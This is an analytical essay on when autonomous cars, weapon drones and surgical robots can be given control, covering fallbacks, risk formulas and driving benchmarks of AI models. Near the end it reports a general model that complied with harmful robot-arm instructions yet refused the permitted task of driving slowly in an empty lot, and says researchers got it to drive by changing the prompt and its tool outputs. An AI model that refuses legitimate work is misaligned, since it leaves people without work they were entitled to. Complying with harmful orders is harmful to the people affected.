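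Breaking off an attack is the safest choice for civilians. Often the attacker loses only the target and a cheap drone, which makes breaking off a practical fallback for many attacks. The consequences are much worse when an interceptor defending a city breaks off, because the missile may get through. An enemy can also exploit this fallback by making its vehicles look unfamiliar so that drones break off. A commander who loses many attacks this way will be tempted to turn down the detector's sensitivity.

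In surgery, the right fallback depends on the stage of the operation. Before a robot has cut anything, it can usually freeze or withdraw its instruments. Once it has cut a vessel that its clips don't fully close, freezing lets the patient bleed. If its gripper is holding the vessel shut, opening the gripper starts the bleeding, and pulling back may tear the tissue. A fixed rule such as "stop and release" could do more harm than the error that triggered it, as pulling over did in San Francisco.

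The surgeon's reaction time matters too. Suppose a vessel loses 100 millilitres of blood a minute, and a surgeon needs 7 seconds to understand the scene and 20 more to clamp the vessel. The patient loses about 45 millilitres, which an adult can easily spare, though it may be enough to hide the vessel from the camera. At a litre a minute, the patient loses 450 millilitres. If the surgeon is in another room or supervising a second operation, the loss could be several times greater.

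SRT-H can correct slips it was trained to handle, such as a missed grasp, without a surgeon. For anything else, it would be safer to ask early. A robot could pause before each cut, with all the clips in place, and wait for a surgeon to confirm that it has clipped the right two tubes. The surgeon can take a minute to look at that point, and refusing would do almost no harm. A bleed after the cut allows no such pause, so a surgeon would still have to be at the console, following closely enough to take over within seconds.

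## Whether control requires broad generalization or only a well-limited task

When a machine hands back control, the remote agent, drone operator or surgeon who takes over has a general understanding of the world that the machine may lack. People disagree about whether a system needs that understanding before it is allowed to act alone, or whether a narrow task and a safe fallback are enough.

### The argument for broad generalization

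1. Open environments, such as streets and battlefields, keep producing situations that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that has only learned particular skills can't handle such situations reliably.
3. People often can't step in fast enough to handle them instead.
4. So a system needs something like people's flexible understanding before they hand over control.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. Developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score doesn't show how a system would cope with something new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but we can't conclude the same about a chess program. This may be why a short driving test is enough for people. It doesn't check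 what a learner would do in a flood, for example, because adults already know a lot about water.

Chollet calls success on new cases from a known distribution "local" generalization. "Broad" generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including situations that a system's creators could not have foreseen. His examples include a Level 5 car and a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. He also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. When Waymo retrains its cars after they enter a closed lane, its engineers adapt to the new situation and give the cars another skill.

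But Chollet considers task performance a perfectly good measure if the whole goal is to handle the task as originally specified, and he doesn't argue that every machine needs broad generalization. A taxi service in a fixed area could meet this condition if its engineers can specify the task completely, including how the car should respond to floods and police officers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence is only efficient skill acquisition. That dispute matters little for control, since passengers need a car that copes with a flood whether or not it counts as intelligent.

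Mary Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, applies the argument to weapons. Cummings is a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published her paper. She sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups:

| Apparent cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
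| The car braked for an obstacle that may not have existed, and another vehicle hit it from behind | 50% |
| The car handled someone else's unexpected action badly | 33% |
| The car missed an obstacle | 10% |
| The car saw the scene correctly but planned badly | 7% |

According to Cummings, engineers had anticipated only the two smaller groups, and the others appeared once the cars drove on real roads. She argues that neural networks match patterns, which resembles reasoning but generalizes poorly under uncertainty. Her main example is the Cruise crash. She writes that the car predicted a collision with the pedestrian at least seven seconds ahead but sped up, and later "forgot" the woman underneath it.

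The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a share can rise while the number of crashes falls. Cummings compares it with about 30% for human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and another vehicle hits them from behind in 30 of them. If driverless cars have 18 such crashes and 18 others over the same distance, they have the 50% share that worries Cummings, but 40% fewer crashes from behind. Teoh's team found a reduction of about that size for Waymo, though it could be due to chance. Some of the cars may still have braked for nothing, but the share alone can't show how often.

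Cummings also says that claims of AI driving better than people are false because remote agents help all the cars. That goes too far, since Waymo has about one agent on duty for every 43 cars, and its crash record measures how well the cars and agents perform together. Her point is more important for weapons, which may have to operate without remote help, because taxi statistics can't show how a machine performs without it.

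Despite these doubts, Cummings doesn't want to ban AI in weapons. She considers a ban impractical because the same technology has many civilian uses. She recommends physical test ranges, shared test protocols and human certification of each system, since simulation alone may miss failures that nobody thought to simulate. Physical tests can find more of these failures, but not all of them if battlefields keep producing unforeseen situations.

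### The argument for a limited task

1. Operating conditions can keep most unfamiliar situations away from a system.
2. A reliable fallback makes the remaining ones safe enough.
3. A measured record shows how much harm is left.
4. If that harm is low enough, people can hand over control, even if the system would be helpless elsewhere.

Driverless taxi companies argue along these lines. Waymo (2025) asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptably low", including in rare, dangerous situations, and admits that the industry has no agreed way to decide. According to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox adds up the remaining risks from hardware, software and operations in the conditions where its vehicles operate, and aims to be significantly safer than a human driver.

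An older example is the Harpy, a drone weapon whose single job is to hunt radars. Mind Matters (2023) contrasts it with self-driving cars, which meet a huge variety of conditions, and draws the lesson "keep it simple". Chatham House, a British policy institute, similarly argues that autonomous systems work best in surroundings with little uncertainty.

A rough formula shows what the argument needs:

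Total harm = r + u · (1 − d · s) · h

Here r is the harm within familiar conditions, u is how often unfamiliar ones arise, d is the chance that the system detects them, s is the chance that its fallback then works, and h is the average harm if detection or the fallback fails. Under this formula, control does not require broad generalization as long as the second term stays small.

Suppose a taxi meets 20 unfamiliar situations per million miles, d and s are both 90%, and each failure causes 0.01 injuries on average. These situations would add about 0.04 injuries per million miles, roughly 5% of the human rate in RAND's report. Suppose a surgical robot with the same d and s finds unexpected anatomy in 50 of every 1,000 patients, and each failure causes 0.5 serious injuries on average. It would cause almost 5 serious injuries per 1,000 patients. The same detector and fallback could therefore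 be good enough for the taxi but not for the robot.

### Whether the limits hold

The argument can fail because the people who set operating conditions don't fully control u in the formula. Waymo accepts that each new place exposes its cars to new uncertainty and risk, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025).

The San Francisco storm of November 18, 2026, is a good test because Waymo expected it. The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. A company can learn from a forecast that a city will be wet, but not which junction will flood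 first. The limits still helped, because fewer cars were out when the water rose.

Police officers can stop traffic on any road in any weather, so a company can't avoid them by limiting where or when its driverless cars operate. The cars have to be able to follow police directions, and they also have to handle ambulances, roadworks and school buses. These situations are foreseeable, so in principle they don't require broad generalization, but they vary so much that training on a list of examples may not be enough.

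An enemy can raise u and lower d on purpose. If the number of unfamiliar situations in the taxi example rose a hundredfold, they would cause about 3.8 injuries per million miles, nearly five times the human rate. A narrow task makes a weapon more predictable and less exposed to such tactics, but it doesn't make the weapon's attacks acceptable. An enemy can defeat a Harpy drone by switching off its own radars, which leaves the drone with nothing to attack. But even when a Harpy correctly finds a radar, it can't judge whether the people living nearby make the attack unlawful.

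In surgery, the hospital can choose the patient, the instruments and the lighting, but part of the anatomy stays hidden until the operation begins. Robots that mill bone avoid most of this problem because a scan shows the bone in advance.

A measured record includes any floods and police officers the system has already encountered, even if nobody listed them. But it includes them only as often as they occurred. A good record therefore supports handing over control in places where that rate is fairly stable, which is much more true of a city than of a battlefield.

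### Whether people meet the standard

People generalize broadly and still make many mistakes. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin. In Bloomberg's account of Project Maven, soldiers misidentified about one tank in six. Surgeons sometimes cut the bile duct because they mistake it for the duct they meant to cut.

Many human mistakes happen in familiar situations, when people know what to do but are tired, drunk or distracted. Suppose human drivers cause 95 injuries in familiar situations and 5 in unfamiliar ones. A machine that cuts the familiar injuries by 80% causes 19. Even if it caused 16 times as many injuries as people do in unfamiliar situations, its total would be 99, slightly below the human total of 100. This calculation supports the limited-task argument on city streets, where most harm seems to come from ordinary driving, but it would favour human drivers if unfamiliar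 situations caused most of the harm.

People also work within limits. A surgeon qualifies for certain operations and may call a colleague when one goes wrong. A new driver may have to avoid driving at night. These arrangements rely on people noticing when a situation is beyond their ability. They do this imperfectly, but often without having practised that exact situation. Mistakes also vary more between people than between vehicles in an automated fleet.

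No person can handle every situation, so it would be inconsistent to demand that a machine do so. But it is reasonable to ask for more direct evidence of a machine's abilities than of a person's, because success at ordinary driving is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person.

### Models that combine vision, language and action

Developers are also trying to give machines broader abilities. Vision-language-action models start from a model trained on large amounts of text and images, then learn from recordings of driving or robot movement. A company may have no recording of a sofa on a freeway, but the original model has probably learned from other images what a sofa is and that it won't move out of the way.

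*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes roughly three steps in Nvidia's Alpamayo driving model. The system first turns camera images and a written instruction into a form that the language model can process. The language model then writes out its reasoning, for example that a lane is closed and the car should move left. Finally, an action decoder uses the images and this reasoning to produce a path. In *SteerVLA* (2026), a high-level model instead gives short commands to a separate low-level driving model.

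In surgery, such a model takes camera images and an instruction such as "cut the tube between the clips", and outputs instrument movements. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) notes that most work so far concerns perception or a single arm, although surgeons usually need several instruments at once. Chen's team tested two models of this type, π0 and GR00T-H, on pig tissue. After training on surgical videos, neither cut abnormal tissue more reliably than ACT, a simpler model without language. GR00T-H did much better than ACT at picking up a needle, so broader training helped with that task but made no clear difference in cutting.

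### Tests on rare driving situations

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected 1,000 unusual scenes over two years, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They scored each model's planned path from 0 (a crash) to 10 (driving like an expert). A path that is safe but ignores the navigation instruction gets at most 4. They also checked how often a model did everything that its written reasoning proposed:

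| Model | Type | Average score | Followed its reasoning fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Driving model without written reasoning | 3.3 | – |
| DMAD | Driving model without written reasoning | 3.5 | – |
| AutoVLA | Driving model with reasoning | 3.1 | 29% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model with reasoning | 5.1 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose model | 4.1 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose model | 4.2 | 33% |

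The two general-purpose models, which had no special driving training, did better than three of the four driving models in the table. This is evidence of broad generalization, especially as neither is its maker's strongest model. But even the best average is far below expert driving. The test was also open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the models could recover from their own mistakes.

The written reasoning doesn't seem to explain Alpamayo 2's lead. When Wagner's team hid the reasoning from the model's action decoder, the score barely changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. But for eight of the ten reasoning models they tested, carrying out the stated plan with a simple simulation of the car's motion gave better results than the path the reasoning model produced. In these cases, the plan was right but the model failed to turn it into movement.

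*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often driving models mention nonexistent objects in their reasoning. In simulated scenes with a pedestrian, ORION did so 60–72% of the time, compared with 3–21% for two versions of Alpamayo. ORION had trained in that simulator and Alpamayo had not, so unfamiliar images can't explain ORION's higher rate.

Objects that a model invents in its reasoning can affect its driving. On one simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its reasoning described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time. ORION's text also affected its path, but the meaning of the text did not, because shuffling the words made almost no difference.

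Nguyen's team therefore found that Alpamayo's reasoning had a strong effect, while Wagner's team found a weak one. The simulator may explain the difference, because its images were unlike Alpamayo's training data and may have made the model rely more on the text. If so, invented details would matter most in unfamiliar conditions, where people hope reasoning will help.

Slow planning is another obstacle. *FactorDrive* (2026) reports that its reasoning model took an average of 3.46 seconds to plan a path on a powerful data-centre chip. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 46 metres in that time. Engineers can make such models faster, or use a fast system to drive with guidance from a slower one, as Waymo does.

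### What general AI progress implies for physical control

General-purpose models have improved very quickly at unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the test that Chollet proposed in 2019, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

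This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can only apply skills it has practised. It also makes part of Cummings's paper outdated, since the paper relies on studies of GPT-4 and other older models to argue that generative AI can't reason reliably about space or mathematics. But puzzles don't change while the model is thinking, and mistakes in them don't injure anyone.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models in a real Toyota Corolla. Each model saw camera images and set the steering and speed on a 127-metre course marked by cones in a parking lot, with a person ready to brake. The car could keep moving while the model thought. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt. It then chose to drive more slowly and look more often, and finished on its second attempt in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, whereas a person would need less than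 a minute.

None of the other three models got past 45%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 9% to 45% over three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 diagnosed their mistakes fairly well but kept failing at the first corner. The median time before a new driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable.

Astra's improvement after one failure is the kind of learning Chollet had in mind, and it is remarkable for a model that probably had little driving-specific training. However, each model had only one series of attempts, and Astra succeeded on a course it had already partly seen. The test also had no traffic, and newer models have come out since.

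How reliable a general model must be depends on its role. Suppose a model had solved 1,000 unfamiliar problems in a row, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3%. If it made one driving decision a second at 30 miles per hour, that rate would allow a mistake every 2.8 miles. If it only handled unfamiliar situations that came up once in 10,000 miles, the same rate would allow one mistake per 3.3 million miles. A general model could therefore be useful as an adviser long before it is reliable enough to do all the driving. The car would still have to detect when it needs the model's help and be able to wait safely for the answer.

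Remote assistance seems a good place to try this, because a stopped car can often wait five seconds. Enough copies of a model could also handle requests from hundreds of cars at once, which Waymo's agents couldn't do during the power cut in San Francisco. But a model that hallucinates details could wrongly tell a car that a school bus has switched off its signals, as the agent in Michigan did, and many copies might make the same mistake.

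Weapons have fewer chances to wait. A small drone may be unable to carry a large model or reach one by radio, and an enemy would look for ways to deceive it. Better general reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse a harmful order. Ramabadran and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. Yet while they were developing their own test, the same model often refused to drive a car slowly around an empty parking lot, even when they told it that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake. It drove consistently only after they changed the prompt and what its tools reported. A commander would need to know in advance which orders such a model would carry out, and these results suggest that small changes in wording can affect whether it obeys.

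In surgery, a general model could help before an irreversible step, for instance by checking whether the clipped tube is the cystic duct. That would use its knowledge of unusual anatomy without giving it control of the scissors. Controlling them would also require judging depth, force and the movement of soft tissue within fractions of a second, and a model's success at solving puzzles is almost no evidence that it can do this.
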